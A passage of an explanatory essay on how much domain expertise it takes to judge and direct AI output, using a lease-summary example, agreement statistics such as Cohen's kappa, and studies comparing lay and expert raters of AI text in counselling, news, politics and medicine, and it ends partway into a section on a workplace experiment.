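# How much domain expertise it takes to judge AI output, and how non-specialists design evaluations

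## What evaluating AI output involves and which parts need knowledge of the field

Evaluating AI output means deciding whether an AI system's work is good enough for its purpose and, if the system will produce a lot of it, how often it falls short. Developers evaluate output to compare models. Customers now have to evaluate it too, and many of them commission work in fields they do not know. Domain expertise is knowledge of the field the work belongs to, such as law or nutrition, as distinct from skill with AI tools. A non-specialist is someone who must direct or judge work without that knowledge. The practical question is how far written criteria, collections of test cases and indirect checks can substitute for that knowledge.

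Suppose a property manager with no legal training has an AI system summarise the several hundred commercial leases she looks after, each on a single page. She can judge whether a summary is clear and short enough to use, and she can check its dates and rent against the lease. According to one summary, the tenant may leave at the end of year five on six months' notice, and she finds both figures in clause 8. But a schedule forty pages later allows this only if the tenant has paid every sum due by the leaving date, and the AI has left that condition out. A property lawyer would have looked for such a condition, because landlords often attach one and the tenant can then lose the right to leave early over a small unpaid bill. The manager doesn't know to look for it, so the faulty summary seems good to her, and slightly better than the others because it is shorter.

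### Four jobs

The manager has a bigger task than judging one page when she decides whether to rely on the system for all her leases. That decision involves four jobs, which require different amounts of legal knowledge.

She must first choose the test cases. An evaluation set is a fixed collection of cases on which someone judges an AI system's outputs; here it would be a few dozen leases. She can draw them at random from the filing cabinet without knowing any law, but she needs some legal knowledge to make sure the set includes awkward ones, such as a lease amended by a later side letter, because she has to know what makes a lease awkward.

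Then the manager must state what counts as good. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a rater uses to score an output. The rater can usually mark each criterion pass or fail. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 30 legal tasks, and its rubrics give an idea of professional practice. Legal experts wrote them and other legal experts reviewed them. Each rubric awards points for structure, style and substance and subtracts points for invented or irrelevant material. The manager could write the criteria on structure and style herself, but "States every condition on the tenant's right to leave early" has to come from somebody who knows that such conditions exist. Error analysis, which means reading a sample of outputs and grouping the faults before writing any criteria, will give her more criteria, but only for faults she can notice.

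Specialists also go wrong at this stage, because being qualified in one part of a problem does not guarantee a complete list of criteria. *Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) treats deciding which knowledge a problem calls for as a technical judgement in its own right. Its example is the fallout from Chernobyl on the sheep farms of Cumbria in northern England. Government scientists took the problem to be one of radioactive half-lives, soils and vegetation, so they did not see that the farmers' knowledge of keeping sheep on those hills was relevant.

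The third job is applying the criteria, and some criteria take more expertise to apply than others. Anyone can tell whether a summary includes the notice period, but checking that it includes every condition takes someone who can recognise a condition the drafter has not labelled as one. The manager can also skip the list and use pairwise comparison, judging which of two outputs is better without scoring either. This suits qualities that are hard to list, including those that rest on tacit knowledge, which is what experienced practitioners can recognise or do but cannot fully put into words, though it helps only if the person comparing has that knowledge. Or she can give the scoring to an AI judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs (papers also call it an LLM-as-a-judge, an autograder or an autorater).

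Last, someone has to check that the scores track quality. Evaluators usually test every other judge against the expert verdict, a specialist's judgement of an output. The error to look for is the false pass, an output that passes a check but that a competent specialist would reject. Checking the scores is the hardest job to do without domain expertise, but it may need only a little of a specialist's time. A lawyer can read forty summaries, for example, when paying for all of them to be read would cost too much.

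Yang and colleagues explain why this last job is difficult even for lawyers. Every scoring method is itself a definition of quality, so none can serve as a neutral standard for the others. Researchers have tried three ways around this. The first is to measure whether raters agree with one another, but raters can agree because they all respond to the same surface features. In the lease case, for example, ten property managers would all pass the faulty summary. The second is to compare scores with outside results, but in law the facts of a case can make a strong brief lose or a weak one win. The third, which Yang and colleagues used, is to produce outputs of deliberately different quality and check whether a method ranks them in the right order.

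### Cohen's kappa

Comparing two sets of verdicts calls for a number, and raw agreement is a poor one when most outputs are acceptable. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement between two raters that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* has the standard formula:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the share of outputs on which the two raters agree. $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned passes and fails at random, at their usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters agree as often as they would by chance.

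Suppose the manager and a lawyer judge the same 100 summaries and each passes 90. By chance both would pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and both would reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so $P_e$ is 0.82. If they actually agree on 90 summaries, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The full count explains the drop:

| | Lawyer passes | Lawyer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager passes | 85 | 5 | 90 |
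| Manager rejects | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The lawyer rejected ten of the 100 summaries and the manager passed five of those, so half the bad work got through even though the two agreed on 90% of the summaries. If the manager had passed all 100 without reading them, they would still have agreed 90% of the time, but their kappa would have been zero.

Statisticians have long complained that kappa is too low when one verdict dominates. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials. They agreed 84% of the time on whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, yet kappa was 0.04 because nearly every trial had randomised individuals. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* objects that kappa cannot credit raters for their expertise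 when they give the same common verdict because they correctly see that most cases deserve it. Zec and colleagues recommend an alternative called AC1, which gave 0.88 for the same data. It uses the same formula as kappa but calculates $P_e$ so that it never exceeds 0.5.

For the manager's purpose that advice looks wrong. AC1 is 0.88 in the table above but 0.89 for a manager who passes everything unread, so it scores the person who catches nothing slightly higher. The trial data show a similar problem. On the type of trial design, the evaluators agreed 72% of the time, with a kappa of 0.23 and an AC1 of 0.78. Zec and colleagues say that the evaluators lacked the expertise to tell the less common designs from the standard one, so some of that agreement came from making the same mistakes. Kappa is the safer summary here, but it is best read alongside the number of false passes, which was five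 out of ten, and ten rejected summaries are very few to generalise from.

*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* also distinguishes reliability, which is agreement between two ordinary raters, from validity, which is agreement between a rater and a trusted standard. The same formula can measure either, but a kappa between two non-specialists measures only reliability.

### Judging experts without being one

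Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces the manager's difficulty to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. In Goldman's version, a novice faces two people who claim to be experts and disagree, and he has no opinions about their field that he trusts enough to decide who is right. He has five possible sources of evidence: the arguments each side offers, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the two (including credentials), signs of their interests or biases, and their track records.

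An expert's arguments are of limited help to a novice because much of their content is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot establish its truth from his own knowledge. The novice can still notice who has an answer to every objection. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of expertise, but he treats it with caution because polish can imitate it. Levy (2024) goes further in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, arguing that a well-prepared debater will always outshine a genuine expert who is not also a skilled debater. Since language models write smoothly about nearly anything, the manager should give fluency almost no weight.

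Agreement has a precise condition attached. Let X and Y be two experts who both believe some hypothesis H. Goldman shows that Y's agreement adds to the evidence X has already supplied only if

$$P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ true}) > P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ false})$$

Y must be at least somewhat more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. A guru's devoted followers fail this test, however many there are. A second run of the same AI model on the same lease comes close to failing it, because whatever made the model miss the schedule the first time will probably make it do so again. Levy replies that establishing independence between experts takes detailed knowledge of the field, because legitimate scientists constantly rely on one another and an outsider cannot tell healthy reliance from herding. He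 concludes that people use Goldman's criteria to extend trust they already have, and that the criteria are of little use to anyone who does not yet know whom to trust.

But Levy also allows, in a footnote, that deciding between two answers arguably takes less expertise than producing one from scratch, because the judge can build on whatever the two have in common. The most developed account of how much less it might take comes from the sociology of science. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, a fluency in the field's language that a person can acquire by talking with practitioners, without ever practising. They hold that people with interactional expertise can make technical judgements as well as practitioners can, and that peer review and the assessment of grant applications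 would be impossible without this kind of expertise.

Their main example is Collins himself, who spent years among gravitational-wave physicists. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, director of the LIGO detector project. Barish held that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the level the project needed, so all that remained was to build the same thing four kilometres long. Collins could not have built either machine, but he found the right question to ask, which was whether the prototype had used power recycling, a configuration the large machines would depend on. It had not. When Collins asked whether the new configuration could add noise of its own, Barish granted that it could, though he considered such noise tedious to remove and no threat in principle.

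The manager does not need to be able to draft a lease to judge a summary of one, but she would need to spend a long time among people who do draft them. Collins had spent nearly a decade among physicists before he passed a test in which judges tried to tell his written answers from a physicist's, and that test excluded mathematical questions. Collins and Evans also warn that a clear account of a science leaves readers feeling that they understand it when they do not, a warning that applies with some force to AI explanations. The line between discussing a field and contributing to it is also unsettled. Collins, Evans and Weinel admit that they still cannot place peer reviewers, who mostly talk about other people's work but plainly contribute to it.

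That leaves track records, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can use them because a statement that only experts can judge now (esoteric) may become one that anyone can judge later (exoteric). Hardly anyone today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone outdoors there on that day will know. A novice can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that a forecaster who keeps being right about such things must have some special way of knowing.

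How well a non-specialist can judge a field by its results depends on the field. Nguyen (2018), in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a domain obvious if it produces results that an average adult can assess, as when a mechanic gets a dead car to start, and subtle if it does not. Number theory is subtle, and Nguyen says he cannot tell a good proof in it from machine-generated garbage. Outsiders can still trust a subtle field if an obvious one relies on it. For example, they can trust particle physics because nuclear engineers use it to build reactors that visibly run. Nguyen calls a subtle field without such a link a cognitive island, where only an expert can recognise another expert. He considers morality and aesthetics the most likely examples.

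Courts rule on commercial leases, and people lose money when the drafting is bad, so the field is not an island. For the manager, lease law is something like what Nguyen calls a cognitive swamp, where tests exist but are so obscure or hard to apply that the field behaves like an island for a while. The manager can rely on human lawyers because a profession licenses them and she has reason to trust that profession. That trust does not extend to text from an AI system.

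### When checking is easier than producing

Some work is so much easier to check than to do that evaluating it is hardly a problem. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of sudoku, which takes many attempts to solve but is trivial to check once the grid is finished. The blog post *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) adds program code, which one can run, mathematical proofs, which software such as Lean can check, and web addresses, which a reader can click. The rules for a correct sudoku or proof are complete before anyone starts, and applying them takes no judgement.

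Anyone can click a cited web address to confirm that the page exists, and a careful non-specialist can usually tell by reading the page whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Judging whether it is the right authority to cite, or whether a later ruling has overturned it, takes knowledge of the field. Similarly, passing a set of tests shows that a program is correct only as far as those tests go, and choosing the tests can also require knowledge of the field.

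The manager can check what the summary says more easily than she can check what it leaves out. If she has the AI attach a clause number to every statement, she can look each one up, and she will catch invented dates and miscopied sums with little effort. But the fault in her summary is an omitted condition, which has no clause number for her to look up. To confirm that nothing important is missing, someone who knows what would be important has to go through the whole lease, and that is most of the work of writing the summary.

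Time might expose the bad summary, as an eclipse tests an astronomer's forecast, but outcomes are a poor way to judge this kind of advice. The condition matters only if the tenant tries to leave in year five with a bill outstanding. Most tenants in that position may stay, or may happen to have paid, and then the bad summary causes no trouble and is counted as a success. If there is a dispute, its result will depend on the parties and the court as well as on the summary, so judging the summary by the result would confuse quality with outcome, a problem Yang and colleagues describe for legal briefs. Whatever the manager learns after five years will also be about an AI system that its developer replaced long ago.

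## How well non-specialists judge AI output compared with experts

Several research teams have had lay people and experts judge the same texts. In some of these comparisons, the lay people came close to the experts, and in others they hardly agreed with one another. The results depend on what the raters had to judge and who the lay people were. Some teams used acquaintances or doctoral students, while others used crowd workers, who do small paid tasks anonymously online.

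### Counselling and emotional support

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that helps people change habits such as smoking. Practitioners often use reflections, which briefly restate what the client seems to mean. In *Are Experts Needed?*, Wu, Balloccu and colleagues (2023) asked nine practitioners and nine acquaintances with no experience of the method to judge reflections by real therapists and by language models. Each rater read about 14 turns of dialogue and marked each reflection as coherent or not, without knowing its origin. Three lay people and three experts judged every reflection, so each group gave it a score from 0 to 3. The correlation between the two groups' scores, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.74 for reflections by GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 0.44 for those by its stronger successor, GPT-3.

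Agreement between experts and lay people dropped from GPT-2 to GPT-3, both now long obsolete. Part of the drop is probably statistical, because when most replies are good there are few bad ones to agree about. The experts' agreement among themselves also fell, from 0.44 to 0.04 on a relative of Cohen's kappa. But the two groups also began to judge replies differently. Experts accepted 38% of GPT-2's replies and lay people 41%, whereas experts accepted 82% of GPT-3's replies and lay people only 65%. Much of that gap came from replies that lay people rejected as parroting the client. A reflection is supposed to echo the client, so they were probably marking down good practice.

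In *Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?* (2023), Ehud Reiter recalls a 2009 evaluation of weather forecasts in which lay people and experts gave much the same results. But he argues that lay evaluation becomes less useful as generated text improves, because the remaining problems are subtler or because fluency hides them.

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied supportive replies that GPT-5.6 wrote to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. Raters judged how far each reply soothed the poster, offered another way to see the situation, or endorsed the poster's own account of who was to blame. Two annotators from a university counselling programme coded 60 replies. Ninety-four American adults rated the same 60 replies and 30 others, with about three people rating each reply.

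| | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two experts with each other (weighted kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Lay raters with one another (intraclass correlation) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Average lay score with average expert score (weighted kappa) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The top two rows use different statistics, so their values can't be compared exactly. Weighted kappa is Cohen's kappa with partial credit for near misses. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between replies, rather than from differences between raters or noise. Still, 0.08 is very little agreement on either measure. One lay rater's score carries little information, but the bottom row shows that the average of three tracks the experts moderately well.

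A majority of lay raters noticed endorsement in only 18 (60%) of the 30 instances where both experts agreed it was present, even though the raters had a definition in front of them and were looking for it. With so few instances, the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) uses the same statistic to compare experts with each other and crowd workers with experts. Three experts and a set of crowd workers answered the same 21 questions about 200 supportive conversations. Agreement, measured by median weighted kappa, was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. The crowd also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48% of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought the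 reply validated the person's feelings or showed understanding, while no two experts disagreed in this way.

Lay people came close to the experts when judging whether a reply made sense, but did much worse when judging what kind of support it gave. However, the two comparisons also used different kinds of raters, because Wu and colleagues chose people they knew and could monitor.

It is also unclear whether experts should be the standard here. For one set of conversations, Kumar and colleagues had ratings from the people who had asked for support. On six of nine questions, the crowd's ratings were closer to the support seekers' than the experts' were, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowd and the support seekers were both simply generous. But if a reply is meant to make someone feel understood, that person's view is at least part of the evidence,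 while a counsellor's expertise is in judging whether the reply follows good practice.

### News summaries and political texts

Judging a news summary takes no specialist knowledge of its subject, so news summaries are a useful comparison. SummEval is a public collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts in summarisation research and five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, relevance and fluency. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed these ratings and added two AI judges, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but also works for graded scales and more than two raters. A negative value means raters disagree more than they would by chance.

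| | Crowd | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | One expert against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Consistency | −0.35 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Relevance | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Fluency | −0.39 | −0.38 | −0.19 | 0.57 |

The first three columns compare each source with the median of the three experts. The crowd was much further from the experts than either AI judge was on coherence, consistency and relevance. On fluency, the crowd and both AI judges matched the experts poorly.

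The negative alphas overstate how poorly the crowd did. Experts gave most summaries nearly full marks for consistency and fluency, while the crowd's most common mark was 4 on everything, and alpha falls when a rater regularly marks a point too low. On coherence, however, the experts' marks were well spread, and the crowd's alpha of 0.02 indicates almost no relation between the two groups' marks.

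The crowd workers nevertheless agreed with one another more than the experts did in their first round of rating. SummEval reported an alpha of 0.49 for the crowd workers and 0.41 for the experts. Agreement shows that ratings are consistent (reliability), not that they are correct (validity), so anyone who checked only agreement would have preferred the crowd.

Political scientists write detailed codebooks for classifying texts in bulk, so their work is a good test of how much instructions can help a non-expert. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), three doctoral students in political science, repeated classification tasks from 14 published studies. They did the tasks themselves and also gave them to 13 AI models and 165 crowd workers. For two of the tasks, on climate security and fiscal policy, they also recruited five specialists with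 doctorates and publications or current work on those topics. Everyone used the same codebook. Each task had ten easy texts, on which the AI models agreed most, and ten hard ones, on which they agreed least.

| Share of identical labels | Easy texts | Hard texts |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with each other | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| Specialists and doctoral students | 90.0% | 55.5% |
| Specialists and AI models | 89.5% | 56.4% |
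| Specialists and crowd workers | 68.3% | 65.8% |
| Crowd workers with each other | 60.4% | 65.6% |

On the easy texts, attentive non-specialists with a good codebook did nearly as well as specialists. But these non-specialists were doctoral students in political science, who are closer to junior lawyers from another department than to lay people like the property manager. The crowd workers were lay people, and even on the easy texts they agreed with the specialists only about two-thirds of the time, on a yes-or-no question where guessing can often get half the answers right.

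### Medical answers

A medical answer can read well and still be dangerously wrong, so medicine comes closer to the manager's problem. For *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 each answer 30 questions that people had posted on a medical forum. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had produced them. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT highest on accuracy, completeness and appropriate urgency, while the lay people rated all three favourably and about equally.

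However, physicians scored accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while lay people scored ease of understanding, trustworthiness and whether they could act on the answer. Lay people's ratings were a poor guide to which model a physician would choose, but the study can't show that lay people misjudge accuracy, because it didn't ask them to judge it. For individual answers, lay people tended to put more trust in the Gemini answers that physicians considered more accurate. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand.

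Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. Physicians first labelled a set of AI answers as high or low in accuracy, and 300 non-experts then evaluated those answers alongside answers by doctors from an online health service. The non-experts could not reliably tell the AI's answers from the doctors'. They also considered the low-accuracy AI answers as valid as the doctors', which makes those answers false passes in the terms used here.

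*Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026) reports a smaller trial in which people with and without a medical background gave simplified diabetes answers almost the same average trust rating, 4.00 and 4.02 out of 5. This is very weak evidence that experts judge no better, because the trial had only ten participants and 49 ratings, with very few ratings from the medical group. The overall average for ease of understanding was 4.76, close to the lay group's 4.78 and far from the medical group's 3.50, so nearly all the ratings must have come from the lay group.

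Many faults in AI medical answers are omissions. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) tested Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, against rubrics written by physicians. The summaries earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% of those for completeness. Of the accuracy points they lost, 89% were for missing content and 11% for errors in the text. How well the cited sources supported a summary had no relation to these scores.

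For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), fifteen physicians evaluated chatbot answers. The faults they had to look for included omissions like the missing condition in the lease summary, which can occur even when every sentence in an answer is true. In one example, a self-described alcoholic asks how to quit drinking, and the answer doesn't mention that withdrawal can be physically dangerous. In another, a parent asks about a child's fever, and the answer doesn't say that a baby under three months with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care.

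### Why lay raters go wrong

A lay rater may misjudge a text because they lack the relevant knowledge, aren't paying attention, or are responding to how fluent or agreeable it is. These causes need different remedies. Better pay and supervision can fix inattention, but they don't give raters knowledge they lack, such as facts about alcohol withdrawal.

Inattention probably explains much of what crowd workers got wrong. On the easy political texts, they had the same codebook as the doctoral students but agreed with one another only 60% of the time, compared with 93% for the students. The results on news summaries also suggest inattention, since anyone who reads English can check whether a summary contradicts an article. Haldar and colleagues also found that the crowd's marks for all four criteria rose and fell together, as if each worker had based them on a single overall impression, while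 the experts distinguished between the criteria.

Careless clicking would produce random errors, which would mostly cancel out when several people's marks are averaged. But on SummEval, the median of five workers' marks still bore almost no relation to the experts' marks for coherence. In the empathy study, Kumar and colleagues found that neither averaging the crowd's answers nor giving one group of workers an hour of training brought them up to the experts' level. The crowd workers seem to have shared a standard that differed from the experts'.

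Non-specialists may judge AI output partly by its fluency. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which lay people and physicians made diagnoses with help from an AI system. Explanations by a language model raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing rationale. This suggests that fluency does most harm to readers who lack the knowledge to form an independent view, so fluency and missing knowledge are not really separate causes of poor judgment.

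The counselling study contains a second sign of the same effect. Its raters judged the same 15 therapist replies twice, first mixed with GPT-2's replies and later with GPT-3's. Lay people accepted 84% of the therapist replies the first time and 60% the second. These replies were transcripts of speech, with false starts and repetitions, and Wu and colleagues suggest that they seemed clumsier beside GPT-3's smooth prose. The experts' acceptance also fell, from 82% to 73%, but that change was small enough to be chance.

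There is less evidence that lay raters prefer agreeable text. Chi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 answer each post both as a friend and as a therapist. It endorsed the writer's account more often as a friend, so a preference for agreement should have raised the scores of those replies. Lay raters scored the two roles almost equally for helpfulness, with 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4. They mostly failed to notice the endorsement, and it didn't change how they judged the replies.

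When attentive people still misjudge AI output, the cause is missing knowledge, which can lead them to reject good output or accept bad output. Wu and colleagues' acquaintances were careful but rejected sound reflections because they did not know that echoing a client is good technique. A patient without medical training accepts advice on quitting alcohol that lacks a needed warning because he does not know about the danger.

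The property manager will read her summaries more carefully than a crowd worker earning a small fee, because her own tenants and landlords will suffer from any mistakes. So the worst crowd results overstate how badly she would do on matters she can see. For legal conditions she has never heard of, the results on medical omissions are a better guide than the crowd results.

### Expert disagreement as a ceiling

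Comparing lay people with experts assumes that the experts agree with one another. On the hard political texts, their agreement was 60%, not far above the 50% that two people would reach by tossing coins.

This limits how well anyone can do. Suppose a share $p$ of all specialists, at least half, would give a text the same label. Two specialists chosen at random agree with probability $A = p^2 + (1-p)^2$. The best possible judge always gives the majority's label and agrees with a random specialist with probability $p$. Solving for $p$ gives

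$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

The ceiling is about 97% when $A$ is 0.933, as on the easy texts, and 72% when $A$ is 0.60, as on the hard texts. The true ceiling on the hard texts is even lower if some texts divide specialists more than others. Crowd workers matched the specialists on 66% of labels for hard texts, which is near the ceiling only because the ceiling is lower there. They did hardly better on the easy texts, where 97% was possible. Five specialists and 20 hard texts are too few to draw any conclusion from the crowd's apparent lead over the doctoral students on the hard texts.

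Haldar and colleagues estimated a similar ceiling for news summaries by comparing each expert with the median of the other two. It ranged from 0.75 for consistency to 0.42 for relevance, and both AI judges scored above it on relevance. The comparison slightly favours the AI judges, because they were compared with the median of all three experts, which is steadier than the median of two. Even so, a low score on relevance is weak evidence that a judge is incompetent, since experts themselves disagree about which parts of a news story are important.

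Some expert disagreement comes from vague questions, and better wording can remove it. In the empathy study, experts agreed well on whether a reply explored the person's experiences, which usually means asking a question that anyone can point to. They agreed much less on whether it communicated understanding, which requires guessing what the writer meant. Nakamura and colleagues barely agreed among themselves on one political task, with an alpha of 0.27. After they rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, their agreement rose to 0.64. Agreement among SummEval's experts rose from 0.41 to 0.71 after a second, corrective round, although such a round can also raise agreement because one expert gives way to the others.

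Lay people can judge less well than experts even when the experts often disagree with each other. In Chi and colleagues' study, the two counsellors had a kappa of only 0.40 on endorsement, yet lay raters missed 12 of the 30 instances on which both counsellors agreed. When experts are divided, it is sensible to treat the cases they agree on as the standard and look at the others separately.

### Placing a new task

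None of these comparisons involved leases, and someone with a new kind of task will seldom find a study that matches it. But the results suggest that, before relying on a non-specialist's judgement, it helps to establish whether faults are visible in the output, whether experts agree on what counts as a fault, and how soon a fault has consequences that anyone can notice. A specialist can help answer these questions in a few hours.

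To test which faults she can see, the manager can mark the faults in 20 summaries and then have a lawyer mark the same 20 without seeing her notes. Her detection rate is the share of the faults marked by the lawyer that she also marked. This rate will be rough, since even with 30 faults, Chi and colleagues had a range of more than 30 percentage points. The faults she missed are more informative than the rate, because closer reading will help her catch wrong dates and sums but not omissions.

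A second lawyer should independently judge some of the same summaries. Both lawyers would probably object if a summary left out a condition on the right to leave early, but they might well disagree about whether a one-page summary needs to mention an ordinary duty to keep the premises in repair. That kind of disagreement usually means nobody has decided what the summary is for. The manager can decide that herself, because she knows how she will use it. If the lawyers disagree about what a clause means, there is a real legal uncertainty that one lawyer's verdict on the summary will not settle.

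A non-specialist can learn by trial and error when faults both show up quickly and do little harm, as with a spreadsheet formula that gives an absurd total. Bad advice about alcohol withdrawal can show its effects within days, but the harm is too serious for trial and error. The lease fault is both slow to appear and expensive.

When faults are visible and experts agree, a careful non-specialist can do most of the judging, as Wu and colleagues' acquaintances did with coherence. Hiring an expert helps most when experts agree but the faults are hidden, because there is a right answer that a non-specialist cannot see. The need is more urgent if the consequences are slow to appear. When experts disagree even after someone has clarified the question, one more expert opinion adds little, and it may be better to ask the people the work is meant to serve.

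A single document can contain all of these cases. If the manager can afford only a few hours of a lawyer's time, she should have the lawyer look for what the summaries leave out.

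## How much knowledge it takes to direct AI work in an unfamiliar field

Someone has to direct the AI before anyone can judge its output. Directing it means saying what the work should contain and noticing when it goes wrong. The property manager asks for a one-page summary of a lease, but a property lawyer would also ask for every condition on the tenant's right to leave early, wherever in the lease it appears. Researchers have measured how much such knowledge matters in programming, web articles and product ideas, and their results seem at first to disagree.

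### Expertise in Claude Code sessions

The largest body of evidence is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzes about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, with various Claude models. Claude Code users describe what they want, and an AI agent writes and runs the code. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

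Claude Sonnet 4.6, not a researcher, read the individual transcripts and rated each user's apparent expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or be corrected by it. The rating applies to the task, not the person's job. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never programmed in Python is still an expert if she specifies exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce and catches the case it gets wrong, while a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language is a beginner.

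Anthropic used the same model to judge whether the user had achieved their goal. A session counted as "verified success" only if the transcript also contained at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, code saved to the project's version history, or the user's explicit approval. Anthropic then compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month, estimated value and broad type of occupation.

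| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Verified success rose by about 13 percentage points from novice to intermediate level, and by about five more from intermediate to expert. Anthropic concludes that a working knowledge of the subject brings most of the benefit and deep specialisation adds a little more.

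Experts also got more work out of each instruction. A typical novice prompt produced about five actions and 600 words of output, while a typical expert prompt produced 12 actions and 3,200 words. Most of that gap seems to come from differences in the tasks. After adjusting for the type and value of the work and other factors, Anthropic found that each step up the expertise scale added 9% more actions and 13% more text, or roughly 40% more actions and 60% more text from the bottom of the scale to the top.

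A background in programming mattered less than understanding the task. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. But users choose their own tasks. An accountant who automates her accounts, for example, already understands the work, so the small gap doesn't show how she would do with a task from another field.

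Programming knowledge also helps people who never see the code. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026), 100 students built small web applications by prompting an AI, without being able to look at the code it wrote. The quality of the applications correlated with the students' achievement in computer science (0.39) and with their writing skill (0.29). A correlation of 0.39 means that computer science achievement accounted for only about 15% of the variation in quality.

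### How far to trust the novice-to-intermediate finding

Anthropic's data are observational. Nobody assigned people to be novices, and the adjustments can only remove differences that Anthropic recorded.

A more serious problem is that one model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. The same user may look more expert when a session goes smoothly, because they have little reason to ask basic questions, and more like a novice when Claude keeps failing and they struggle to respond. Success could therefore be influencing the expertise ratings, which would explain some of the link between the two. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agreed with a stronger model on most sessions, but two models can make the same mistake, and Anthropic considers many sessions too long and complex for human labels to settle whether the ratings are right.

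The user's approval is also doubtful evidence. Suppose the property manager made her summaries in Claude Code. She would give precise instructions about length and layout, ask for clause numbers and correct a wrong rent, so the model might well rate her as intermediate. If she then wrote "perfect, thanks" in reply to the summary that left out the condition, her message could count as a hard sign of success.

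If novices approve bad work more often than experts do, their true success rate is below 15% and the real gap is wider than reported. But experts are probably more likely to run tests and save their work properly, which leaves more evidence for work of the same quality and would make the reported gap too wide. This can't explain the whole gap, because partial success requires no such evidence, and 23% of novice sessions fell short of even partial success, compared with 8–9% of the others.

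The Claude Code data give good support to the claim that some knowledge is much better than none, but weaker support to the claim that going from intermediate to expert adds little. An expert's script might be more likely to still work next year or to handle a rare case correctly, and neither advantage would show in a transcript that ends when the tests pass. Software maintainers, for example, sometimes reject code that has passed every test.

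### The GenAI wall

A randomised experiment avoids some of these problems. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, tested whether AI could help people do another occupation's work at IG, a British online trading company. The experiment took place in 2024 with 78 employees, according to *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026). Twelve were web analysts, who regularly write articles for IG's website. The others were 26 marketing specialists, who do related work, and 40 technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists.

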